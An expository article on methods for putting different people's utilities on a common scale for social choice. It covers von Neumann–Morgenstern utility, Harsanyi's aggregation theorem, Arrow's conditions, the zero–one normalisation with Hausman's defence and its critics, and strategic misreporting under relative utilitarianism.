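# Methods for putting different people's utilities on a common scale

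## Why utilities cannot simply be added

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options that person likes better. Economists mostly use utility functions to describe individual choices. But many questions in ethics and public policy involve several people, and a natural way to answer them is to add the numbers across people and choose the option with the highest total. Utilitarianism, which holds that the good is the sum of individual well-being, requires some addition of this kind.

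Each person's utilities are measured in that person's own unit, and nothing in the person's preferences relates that unit to anyone else's. Jeremy Bentham, who popularised utilitarianism, recognised this problem. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". A sum of utilities means nothing until someone chooses a common scale. A normalisation is a rule for choosing that scale by setting one zero and one unit for each person.

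Suppose Ann and Ben have to settle on one of four options.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben × 100 | New sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 101 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, A wins with a total of 10 against 2 for B. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 100 makes B win, 101 to 10, but does not change his preferences. He still likes B and C equally, and likes both more than A and D.

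Some of the options can be ranked without a common scale. Ann prefers B to C and Ben doesn't mind which, so B is better than C. By the same reasoning, A and B are both better than D. Economists call the principle behind these rankings the Pareto condition, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It can't rank A against B, because Ann prefers one and Ben prefers the other.

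### Where the numbers come from

Ann's 10 and 1 represent her choices among lotteries, rather than ratings she made up. The method goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an elementary version of it, which works as follows for Ann.

Ann likes A most and D least, so we set her utility for A at 1 and for D at 0. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and D otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. At some value of p in between she is indifferent, and that value is her utility for B. For Ann, it is 0.1. Multiplying all her utilities by ten gives the column in the table.

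The method works for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms. The person can rank any two lotteries (completeness) and does so without cycles (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't reverse the person's ranking of those two (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity), which is why an indifference point exists.

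The key axiom is independence, which lets us replace a prize in a lottery with anything the person likes equally well. For example, Ann is indifferent between B and a 10% chance of A with D otherwise, so we can replace B with that lottery in a coin toss between A and B. The coin toss then gives a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% chance of A and D otherwise, so its utility is 0.55, the average of the utilities of A and B. The same substitution works for any lottery, so the utility of a lottery equals the expected utility of its prizes. A utility function with this property is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function.

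The choice of A and D as endpoints was arbitrary. Had the construction started from other endpoints, every option x would have received a new number related to the old one by

new(x) = [new(A) − new(D)] · old(x) + new(D).

If a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function u represents Ann's preferences over lotteries, then au + b represents them equally well for any constant b and any positive a, and no other vNM function does. Mathematicians call the change from u to au + b a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example.

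Such a change preserves the ratios between differences in utility. Ann's step from B to A is nine times her step from D to B on every admissible scale. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparisons of this kind have a behavioural meaning. Saying that Ann's step from B to A is larger than her step from D to B means that she would rather toss a coin between A and D than have B for certain. No choice by Ann or Ben tests in the same way whether her step from B to A is larger than his step from A to B.

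Two people's utilities cannot simply be added even if the two make the same choices. In a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) observed that people with identical preferences among lotteries may still differ in their absolute utility levels, because those preferences do not determine the zero point or the unit of either person's utility scale.

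People have also long worried that vNM utilities reflect attitudes to gambling as well as how good outcomes are for a person. Ann might accept a 10% chance of A in place of B because A is enormously better for her, or because she enjoys a gamble. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both thought that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance and that vNM utilities therefore have no place in ethics, but Harsanyi disagreed. This dispute affects what a sum of vNM utilities would measure.

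### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1955 article Harsanyi asked what follows if the evaluation of society as a whole obeys the same axioms as the preferences of its members. His answer is now known as the aggregation theorem. In the compact form that Mongin (1994) gives it, the individuals and a moral observer all have vNM utilities, and the observer is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent. The observer's utility function W must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

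W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b.

Deriving addition from premises that do not mention it can look like a trick. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result step by step for two people, and a similar argument works on the table above. We use the scales on which Ann's and Ben's best options each have utility 1. For the observer's utilities, we set W(D) = 0 and write W(A) = p and W(C) = q for the two one-sided options. We then compare two lotteries.

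- Lottery L: a coin toss between B and D.
- Lottery M: a coin toss between C and a further draw, which yields A with probability 10% and D with probability 90%.

Ann gets nothing from C or D, and by construction she finds the further draw exactly as good as B. So for her L and M are equally good. Ben has an even chance of one of his preferred options under L, and likewise under M. Since neither of them minds which lottery they face, the observer must be indifferent too. The expected values of W are then equal: ½W(B) = ½q + ½(0.1p). Hence

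W(B) = 0.1p + q,

which is Ann's utility for B times p, plus Ben's utility for B times q. The weighted sum comes from the arithmetic of probability. The Pareto condition contributes the link between a lottery that benefits the two people together and one that benefits them separately.

From the observer's standpoint, p is how good it is to move Ann alone from her worst option to her best, and q is how good it is to move Ben alone from his worst to his best. The theorem does not fix either value. An observer with p = 1 and q = 0.01 satisfies every premise, and so does one with p = 0.01 and q = 1. Harsanyi conceded in another note that postulates for an additive welfare function leave room for value judgements to influence the relative weights, and that one can exclude these judgements only to the extent that comparisons of utility have an objective basis.

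*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) describes two other problems with the weights. If the observer is only required to be indifferent when everyone else is, a weight may be zero or negative, so the observer may count Ann's pleasure as a bad thing. The full Pareto condition rules this out. The weights may also not be unique. If Ann and Ben had identical utility functions, any split of a given total weight between them would yield the same social ranking. The weights are unique if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries that only that person cares about. The table meets this requirement because only Ann cares about the choice between A and D, and only Ben about the choice between C and D.

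The economist Amartya Sen raised the remaining objection, that the weights in Harsanyi's set-up may depend on which utility functions one happened to write down. If Ben's function is multiplied by 100, the observer's ranking stays the same only if his weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. His weight therefore measures how much he counts only once someone has fixed the unit of his utility. In response, D'Aspremont and Mongin look for one rule that covers all the vNM functions representing the given preferences. They add an anonymity condition, under which swapping people's utility numbers makes no social difference, and combine it with the full Pareto condition to obtain equal weights for everybody.

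This is a cleaner foundation for the utilitarian formula, but it does not settle the choice between A and B, because equal weights are only as meaningful as the units they are applied to. The rule adds up the numbers, so it picks A from the first pair of columns in the table and B once Ben's numbers are multiplied by a hundred, although the preferences are the same.

Opinions differ on whether the theorem itself involves comparisons between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome took it to assume such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey thought one could derive them from it, given a social ranking that one judges to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi and, more recently, Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons. That seems right for the proof above, where the sum consists of the observer's values p and q multiplied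 by pure numbers. Harsanyi also drew the practical conclusion that an observer who obeys the premises must act *as if* comparing people's utilities, however poor the available evidence.

If well-being is comparable between people, an extra premise fixes the weights. This premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality, says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Given the rest of the theorem, Ann and Ben must then have the same utility at the same level of well-being, up to a constant that cancels out of every comparison. But to use the premise, one must already know which of Ann's situations match which of Ben's in well-being, and lotteries don't reveal that.

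Sen raised a further objection, related to the worry about gambling. Even on a common scale, a sum of vNM utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility (about 4.5) than one person with 10 and another with nothing (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same. An observer who adds these utilities gives priority to the worse off, and so is not a utilitarian. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved mere "representation theorems", results about how to write a ranking down. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply. They assume a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of utilities, and prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks social states by a weighted variant of that sum.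 Their result addresses what the observer is adding, but does not determine the relative sizes of the weights.

### Comparing gains and comparing levels

"Interpersonal comparison" covers two easily confused judgements. One is that Ann would gain more from a concert ticket than Ben would, and the other is that Ann is better off than Ben. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* stresses the distinction because different ethical theories require different judgements.

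Utilitarianism needs to compare gains. If Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses, the sum goes up, regardless of who was better off to begin with. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) express this by specifying which changes to people's utility numbers must leave the social ranking the same. Under cardinal unit comparability, each person's utility t can be replaced by aᵢ + bt, where the constant aᵢ can vary from person to person but the positive factor b is the same for all. This multiplies each option's total by b and adds the same constant to it, so the order of the totals doesn't change. If each person has a separate factor bᵢ, the order can reverse, as it did when Ben's numbers were multiplied by 100.

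Maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, requires comparing people's levels of utility. On the original numbers in the table, it picks B, the only option that leaves neither person at 0. Adding 5 to each of Ben's numbers changes none of his gains or losses between options, but the lower of the two people's numbers is now 5 under A and only 1 under B, so maximin switches to A. Its ranking therefore depends on how the two people's zeros compare. Utilitarianism picks A before and after the change, because the position of each person's zero doesn't affect which option has the largest sum.

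D'Aspremont and Mongin connect this to the aggregation theorem. They show that, for an observer who judges options only by the list of utilities people get, the independence axiom is logically equivalent to the condition of cardinality and unit comparability. They interpret this condition as the minimum comparability compatible with utilitarianism, and they accept that someone may consider it necessary but not sufficient.

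Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts vNM utilities and can compare people's utility levels can also compare their gains. Suppose Ann at D is as well off as Ben at D, and Ann at A is as well off as Ben at B. Then Ann's ten-unit gain from D to A equals Ben's one-unit gain from D to B, which fixes the exchange rate. But being able to compare gains isn't enough to compare levels, because a common unit doesn't determine where the zeros lie. Most proposed scaling rules are meant to set only the unit, so a scale that suits a utilitarian sum may be useless for identifying the worst off.

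### Robbins and Arrow

Many economists have held that neither sort of comparison is possible, or at least that neither belongs in a science. Narens and Luce (1983) quote a typical statement by the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. The argument is that each of us can inspect only our own mind, and that neither introspection nor observed choice reveals how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Lionel Robbins made this argument the orthodox view among economists.

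Robbins (1932) criticized the assumption that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction. He wrote that being told this as a scientific fact filled him with indignation, though he was perfectly willing to accept it as a convenient assumption. He did not call for an end to comparisons between people. He added that even a proof that some policy increased "social utility" would not show that anyone ought to carry it out.

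Harsanyi thought that economists influenced by logical positivism, which dismissed untestable statements as meaningless, had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. He argued that differences between people's utility functions are caused by their genes, education and experience, so one could in principle write a single function V that takes a person's situation and psychological traits and gives the resulting utility. Nobody knows V, so estimates will often be wrong, especially for people whose background is very different from one's own, but this does not make them meaningless. He admitted that some cases are hard, such as telling whether admirers of an esoteric art form feel great enjoyment or are deceiving themselves.

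The two positions are fairly close for present purposes. If V exists but nobody can observe it, anyone who has to add up utilities today must still make an assumption about units, and Robbins allowed that such assumptions can be convenient. One can then ask which assumption is most defensible.

For a long time economists preferred to avoid comparing different people's utilities. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) describes how the difficulties of comparison led economists to fall back on the Pareto condition, and reports that several leading economists complained that this condition cannot guide policy. The choice between A and B in the table illustrates the complaint, because the Pareto condition does not rank them. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes that many modern economists still reject the comparisons. He argues that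 demand theory and the study of Pareto optimality do not need them, but that questions of equality and distribution do.

Arrow studied which rules for social choice are possible using only people's preference orderings. He required the rules to satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the social choice among some options may not depend on anyone's preferences over other options. With at least three options, the only rules that handle every combination of orderings and satisfy both IIA and the Pareto condition are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always determine the social choice. Blackorby and colleagues note that this impossibility disappears if the rule may use utility functions that are to some degree comparable between people.

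IIA matters for scaling because vNM utilities measure strength of preference through lotteries over at least three options. With only A and B, we can learn that Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B, but not how strongly. Measuring the strength of Ann's preference requires a lottery that includes a third option, such as D. A rule that derives her unit from her full list of options therefore makes the social ranking of A and B depend on preferences about C and D, which IIA forbids. Anyone who wants to derive a scale from preferences has to weaken IIA, and some authors think there was little reason to accept it in the first place. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea and, like Harsanyi, blames logical positivism.

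### One number decides the example

Once each person's utilities are rescaled so that the range from worst option to best has length 1, Ann's utilities for options A, B, C and D are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, while Ben's stay at 0, 1, 1 and 0. Rescaling alone does not determine the winner, because the weights are still free. If Ann's range has weight 1 and Ben's has weight w, A scores 1 and B scores 0.1 + w. A therefore wins if w is below 0.9, B wins if w is above 0.9, and they tie at 0.9. C and D never win as long as both people have positive weight.

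Moving from B to A gives Ann nine tenths of what is at stake for her and takes from Ben everything at stake for him. The threshold therefore means that anyone who prefers A judges Ben's whole range to matter less than nine tenths of Ann's.

Choosing the unit for a person's utilities also chooses their weight, so every set of numbers implies a value of w, whether or not anyone intended it. In the raw table, Ben's range is one unit and Ann's is ten, so w = 0.1 and A wins easily. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 100 raises w to 10. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adding without further weights, makes w = 1, and B wins by a small margin. Any other scaling rule, whether it uses the spread of a person's utilities, a bargaining problem or the smallest differences that a person can notice, also has to put w above or below 0.9, and its defenders need to justify giving Ben's range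 that weight.

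## Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1

The simplest way to settle Ben's weight is to count his whole range for exactly as much as Ann's. Take the utility of a person's worst option, min u, and of their best, max u, and replace u by

u*(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

This method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. Economists call this range normalisation, and philosophers usually call it the zero–one rule. Ranking options by the sum of the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

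We get the same rescaled numbers whichever of a person's vNM functions we start from. If we replace u by au + b, the constant b cancels in both differences and the factor a cancels in the division. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 100 therefore no longer changes anything. The rescaled numbers are the indifference probabilities from the lottery method, such as Ann's 0.1 for option B.

The formula requires a best and a worst option. Any finite list has both, but if the options include every possible level of wealth and someone's utility for money has no upper limit, there is no maximum to put in the denominator. The formula also requires a fixed list of options, and this requirement is harder to meet.

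Finally, the method fails for a person who is indifferent among all the options, because the denominator is zero. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an easy fix: they give such a person 0 for every option, so the person has no effect on the ranking. But if someone cares very slightly about one difference on the list and about nothing else, that difference still counts for a full point, and it drops abruptly to 0 if the slight concern disappears.

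The mathematician John Isbell proposed the rule in 1959, and the philosophers Frederic Schick and Richard Jeffrey took it up in 1971. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that both supporters and critics had treated the rule as a way to be fair, but he thinks there is a better argument for it, unrelated to fairness.

### An option that nobody would choose

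With the original four options, B wins by 0.1 points. We then add a fifth option, E, which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben on their original scales. Nobody would propose E, because Ann likes it no better than her worst options and Ben likes it less than any other option.

| Option | Ann | Ben, without E | Sum | Ben, with E | New sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
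| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Ben's range used to run from 0 to 1 and now runs from −1 to 1. Because it has doubled, each of his original units counts for half as much, and his step from A to B shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Ann's step from B to A is still worth 0.9, so A now wins by 1.5 to 1.1. E doesn't have to be very bad to change the result, since any value below −1/9 on Ben's original scale is enough.

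Adding another useless option can reverse this result. Suppose F is worth −10 to Ann and −1 to Ben on their original scales, where A is worth 10 to Ann. Her range also doubles, from 0 to 10 to −10 to 10. Her step from B to A falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and B wins again by 1.55 to 1.5. So whoever writes the list of options can change the outcome without adding anything that could win.

One response is to compute each person's range over every conceivable option, not just those currently available. Ben's range then already includes E, so nothing changes when E becomes available. Peitler and Schlag distinguish these two versions of the rule. If the scale depends on the available options, removing one can change the ranking of the rest, whereas a scale that depends on all possible alternatives violates Arrow's IIA.

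Peitler and Schlag argue that outside options can carry information we ought to use, and they take an example from Pearce. Five kindergarten children face two alternatives. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth, who is ill, dies a terrible death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, the zero–one rule gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, because one toy is the whole difference between each healthy child's best and worst options. If we add alternatives in which one of the healthy children dies, one toy becomes a tiny part of each healthy child's range, so x still scores about 4 but y scores nearly 5. The rule now favors y, which is plainly the better answer, but only because we included alternatives that nobody could choose.

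Another defect of the narrow version, which uses only the current menu, is that it can produce cycles. With two options on the menu, everybody who isn't indifferent gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so adding up the utilities amounts to a majority vote. Ann and Ben, for example, tie on A against B. If three people rank three options as x, y, z, as y, z, x and as z, x, y, then in pairwise votes x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prove more generally that every method that equalises some statistic of people's utilities within each menu produces cycles across menus. They consider this a reason against narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

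The broad version avoids the cycles, but someone must decide how bad things could get. For most people the bottom of the scale would be something like prolonged torture, so ordinary disagreements would take up a tiny fraction of their range. The more a person dreads the catastrophe compared with the matter at hand, the smaller that fraction is. If Ben dreads torture ten times as much as Ann does, relative to their interest in where to have dinner, Ann gets ten times the influence over dinner, which is hard to justify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise people's *expected* range, which is the average over the menus that might come up, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives unlikely catastrophes less influence, but it requires a probability for every menu, and different probabilities can yield different winners.

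### Hausman's argument

Hausman argues against the theory that a person's well-being depends only on how well their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Utility then only indicates where the actual state of the world falls in the person's ranking, so comparing Ann's well-being with Ben's means comparing where that state falls in Ann's ranking with where it falls in Ben's.

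If only the order of the options is meaningful, we can tell only whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below them doesn't help, because the possibilities can be divided into options in more than one way, and once lotteries are allowed there are infinitely many options on either side. Hausman adds that even a successful count would be morally irrelevant, because it would depend on accidents such as what each person can imagine.

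Knowing how strongly people prefer things helps us compare them only if the scale has a top and a bottom. On a scale without limits, every position is infinitely far from both ends. On a bounded scale, we can say what fraction of the way up a person is, and Hausman argues that this fraction is the only correct measure of how well their preferences are satisfied. His argument depends on the claim that everyone at the bottom of their own ranking is equally badly off. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied to any extent, so Ann can't have less preference satisfaction than Ben. Anyone who insists that Ann is worse off must be thinking of utility as something more than preference satisfaction. By the same reasoning, everyone at the top of their own ranking is equally well off.

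He supports this with a thought experiment about changing preferences. Suppose Ann's bottom is lower than Ben's, and she is at it. Her preferences then change to match his, but she stays at the bottom. Judged on her own, she is as badly off as before. But two people with the same preferences in the same position are equally well off, so compared with Ben she must have improved. This contradicts the first judgment, that her well-being has not changed.

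If this is right, the rule sets a common zero as well as a common unit, so it lets us compare levels of well-being as well as gains. It also excludes Harsanyi's proposal of a single function V that predicts anyone's utility from their situation and traits. Hausman grants that we roughly understand how circumstances produce preferences, but says that we need laws connecting preferences and states of the world to some impersonal measure of satisfaction, and that no evidence could support them.

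Hausman's version of the rule uses a person's full ranking of everything they have conceived, so it avoids the reversal caused by adding E to the menu. But he accepts the odd consequence that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the top, while people who are good at imagining misery count as better off.

Hausman argues that moral thinking needs comparisons of well-being, and that the zero–one comparison is the only one allowed by the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. But people at the same point in their rankings often don't seem equally well off, as critics of the rule such as Sen and Rawls had pointed out. Rather than recommend the rule, Hausman concludes that the theory is wrong. He thinks the same is true, though less obviously, of theories that count only informed or rational preferences. He also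 argues that economists can't fall back on the claim that satisfied preferences are merely evidence of well-being. He thinks preference satisfaction is too hard to measure to be good evidence, and that anyone who makes this claim must still explain what well-being is.

Weintraub (1996), in a critical note under the same title, replied that Hausman's arguments for the uniqueness of the zero–one comparison fail. She also argued that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would rule out other plausible theories of the good along with the preference theory. In the uniqueness argument, the step that equates the tops of people's scales looks weaker than the step that equates the bottoms, since two full glasses can hold different amounts of water even though two empty ones can't. Hausman can answer that on the preference theory there is no water, only the fraction to which each glass is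 full. A defender of the theory may reply that we ordinarily think of preferences as strong or weak, and that completely satisfying a strong one does more than completely satisfying a weak one. Hausman's argument works against someone who holds that utility is only a position in a ranking, but it has much less force against anyone who thinks that preferences also have a strength that people's choices don't reveal.

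### Other scales are just as symmetrical

Most people who favour the zero–one rule do so because it treats everybody alike. Amartya Sen called this argument "dubious" in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), in a passage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, because other systems have "comparable symmetry". His example is unit-sum normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and scales the rest so that the utilities of all options add up to 1. It also treats everybody alike, but on the original table it picks A rather than B.

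Sen's objection succeeds against the argument from symmetry. Applying the same formula to everyone rules out favouritism between named people, but many formulas pass that test, and they produce different winners. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a similar complaint by Andrew Sepielli, who asked why one should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. They also think the existence of such alternatives refutes Hausman's claim that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences.

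That seems too quick, since Hausman never relied on symmetry. He could reject unit-sum for the same reason he rejects counting, which is that it depends on how finely we divide the options. If C is a picnic and we list it twice, once with a blue rug and once with a red one, Ben has three favourites instead of two, and each is worth a third of a point instead of a half. Duplicates change nothing under the zero–one rule, which is a real but limited advantage. Because the rule uses only the two end points to set the scale, it ignores everything between them and is extremely sensitive to changes in either one, which is how E reversed the result.

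### People with little at stake

In the sick child's case, the rule goes wrong because people have very different amounts at stake in a particular choice. Widening the set of options fixes this, because getting a toy is no longer the whole distance from anyone's worst option to their best. But widening doesn't help if someone's range is narrow over their whole life. Some people seem to take both triumph and disaster calmly, while others are elated or crushed, and the rule counts the distance from worst to best the same for each of them. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's article, one commenter argued that, under the rule, moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for a human. Another participant answered that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences, but conceded that the rule probably does give animals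 and humans the same weight.

If Harsanyi is right that there are facts about how much people gain, the zero–one rule is correct only where everyone's range happens to be equal. The rule could still be defended as a guess when we know nothing about whose range is larger, because favouring either person then looks arbitrary. But we often do know something, as with the children, and ignorance is no better a reason for equalising ranges than for equalising some other measure of spread.

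Another defence of this rescaling doesn't claim that it measures well-being. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons that computer scientists give for rescaling utilities, and one of them is that it gives every voter an "equal" say. Without rescaling, the outcome favours whoever has the largest numbers. We don't give extra votes in an election to people who care more about the result, partly because we don't trust anyone to judge how much they care. On this view, a person with little at stake is entitled to the full range from 0 to 1, just as an apathetic voter is entitled to a full vote.

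This is a reasonable argument for using a rescaled sum as a voting procedure, but it gives a utilitarian no reason to think that the option with the highest sum does the most good. Under the same principle, giving four children toys could outweigh saving the fifth child's life. The argument also doesn't specifically support the zero–one rule, since Aziz states it for unit-sum, where each voter spreads one unit of utility over the alternatives.

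An equal range also doesn't guarantee an equal say in any useful sense. Suppose that E is worth −99 to Ben rather than −1. His range is now 100 units long, so his utilities for A and B become 0.99 and 1. 99% of his range lies between A and E, an option that was never going to win, which leaves him a stake of only 0.01 in the choice between A and B, compared with Ann's 0.9. A voter who intensely fears one option can therefore lose nearly all influence over the choice among the options that could win.

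### Misreporting

Ben may notice that he does worse by being honest. Rescaling does stop the crudest sort of lie, because people gain nothing by multiplying all their numbers. As Aziz points out, if we divided up goods by adding unscaled reports, someone who claimed enormous utilities for every item would get all of them. But rescaling fixes only the ends of the scale, so people can still report whatever they like for the options in between.

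In the table with E at −1, A wins by 1.5 to 1.1. If Ben claims that A is as bad as E, his report for A drops from its true value of 0.5 to 0, A's total falls to 1.0, and B wins. Any report below 0.1 would have the same effect. His best and worst options stay the same, but he gets an outcome worth 1 to him instead of 0.5. Ann can respond by reporting 0 for B, which makes A, B and C tie at 1. Both are then reporting only zeros and ones, as if ticking the acceptable options on a ballot, and their reports no longer contain the information about strength of preference that the scale was supposed to use.

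Misreporting is risky for someone who doesn't know what others will report. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) examines a related rule for goods, under which everyone's reported values must have the same total and each good goes to whoever reports the highest value for it. A person who reports a higher value for one good has to report a lower value for another, and may lose the second good when they would have won the first anyway.

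When people divide something continuous, we can work out where the exaggeration ends. Suppose Ann and Ben share a cake, and each person's true utility is proportional to the amount they eat. If both are honest, every division gives a total utility of 1, so the rule can't choose between them. Now Ann claims that nine tenths of the cake would satisfy her almost completely. Her reported utility rises faster than Ben's until she has nine tenths, so the division with the highest total gives her that much. Ben can undercut her by claiming that eight tenths would satisfy him, which makes his reported utility rise faster than hers and leaves her with two tenths. The undercutting stops when each claims to be satisfied by half. Claiming to be satisfied by less would then get either of them less cake, and claiming to need more would not get them more, because the other person's reported utility rises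 faster up to one half.

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studies this game for any number of people and any number of divisible goods. Each person reports a utility function, which must increase with the amount of each good and be concave (showing no taste for risk). The rule then divides the goods to maximize the sum of the zero–one utilities. Sobel compares the results with those of an imaginary market in which everyone has the same budget, nobody may buy more of a good than exists, and prices are set so that all the goods are sold. He proves that any allocation such a market could produce, given people's *true* preferences, is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game, a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had shown the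 same for two people under several standard bargaining solutions.

For the cake, the imaginary market gives each person half. With several goods, people end up with different bundles, but nobody has reason to envy another because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle or an equal share of everything. This is a fairly benign result, given that people lie in the process. However, what people buy in a market depends only on how they rank the bundles they can afford. At these equilibria, giving everyone the same utility range in effect gives them equal budgets, so how strongly they prefer one bundle to another no longer matters.

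The theorem doesn't prove that lying always ends this well. Sobel needs further conditions to show that equilibria in which nobody randomises produce only the market allocations. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that nobody had described the full set of equilibria for games of this kind with several goods, and that determining the outcomes required limiting people to linear reports. The proof also assumes that goods can be divided as finely as one likes. Ann and Ben have to pick one of five options, with no bundles to buy or prices to settle, and if both exaggerate, three options tie.

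## Axioms that lead to the zero–one scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights because it deals with one set of preferences at a time. If Ben changed his mind about a single option, an observer could give him a different weight without violating any of the theorem's premises. We can narrow the weights down by requiring the observer to treat related situations alike. Economists have found several sets of requirements that only the zero–one scale satisfies. These derivations support the scale only if their axioms don't already assume that everyone's range of utility counts the same.

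### Five axioms that conflict

Peitler and Schlag start with n people and a finite list of every option conceivable in the setting. The menu is the part of the list that is available now. An aggregation rule takes the menu and everyone's vNM preferences over the full list, and returns a social ranking of the lotteries over the menu. Peitler and Schlag consider five axioms for such a rule.

- **Rationality:** the social ranking obeys the vNM axioms.
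- **Strong Pareto:** if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers x, society does too.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging preferences between people leaves the social ranking unchanged.
- **IIA:** preferences over options outside the menu make no difference.
- **Menu independence:** removing options from the menu doesn't change the ranking of those that remain.

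Arrow never listed menu independence, but he assumed it when he derived the choice from every menu from a single social ranking.

No rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag infer this from Arrow's theorem, but a short direct argument covers the case of Ann, Ben and three options. Menu independence means we can shrink the menu to any two options without changing how society ranks them. By IIA, that ranking then depends only on Ann's and Ben's preferences between the two. By anonymity, if Ann and Ben disagree about the two, it doesn't matter who is on which side. So each pair of options has one fixed social ranking that applies whenever Ann and Ben disagree about it.

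Suppose society ranks A at least as high as B when Ann and Ben disagree about them. Let Ann rank the options A, B, C and Ben rank them B, C, A. Both prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C and therefore A above C. This settles how society ranks A and C whenever Ann and Ben disagree about them. Now let Ann rank the options A, C, B and Ben rank them C, B, A. Both prefer C to B, so society ranks A above C and C above B, and therefore A strictly above B. The same reasoning shows that if A loses one of its disputes, it loses both. This holds for every option, so each of the three either wins both its disputes or loses both. Two of them must then have the same record, which is impossible because one of the two must win the dispute between them and the other must lose it.

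To avoid this result, we have to give up part of IIA or part of menu independence. The sick child's case was an argument against IIA. Peitler and Schlag argue against menu independence with an example of Sen's, in which the other available options change which choice is fair. Someone at a dinner table may happily take an apple when there are two in the basket, but leave the last one.

### Options that extend nobody's range

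Peitler and Schlag use one definition to weaken both axioms. An option outside a set is *comparable* to the set if every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, where the lottery may differ from person to person. Each person therefore finds a comparable option no better than their best option in the set and no worse than their worst.

In the original example, D is comparable to A, B and C, because Ann likes it as much as C and Ben likes it as much as A. The useless option E is not comparable to the other four, because Ben finds it worse than any lottery over them. The weakened menu independence applies only when the removed options are comparable to the remaining ones. Removing D therefore can't change the ranking of A, B and C, but removing E can. The weakened IIA lets society ignore preferences about options outside the menu only if those options are and remain comparable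 to the others.

If we keep IIA and weaken menu independence, the only rule that satisfies the axioms is to add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the current menu. Peitler and Schlag call this menu-contingent utilitarianism. If we keep menu independence and weaken IIA instead, the only rule is setting-contingent utilitarianism, which adds up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over all possible options. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options (eight for Ann and Ben), although the menu can be smaller.

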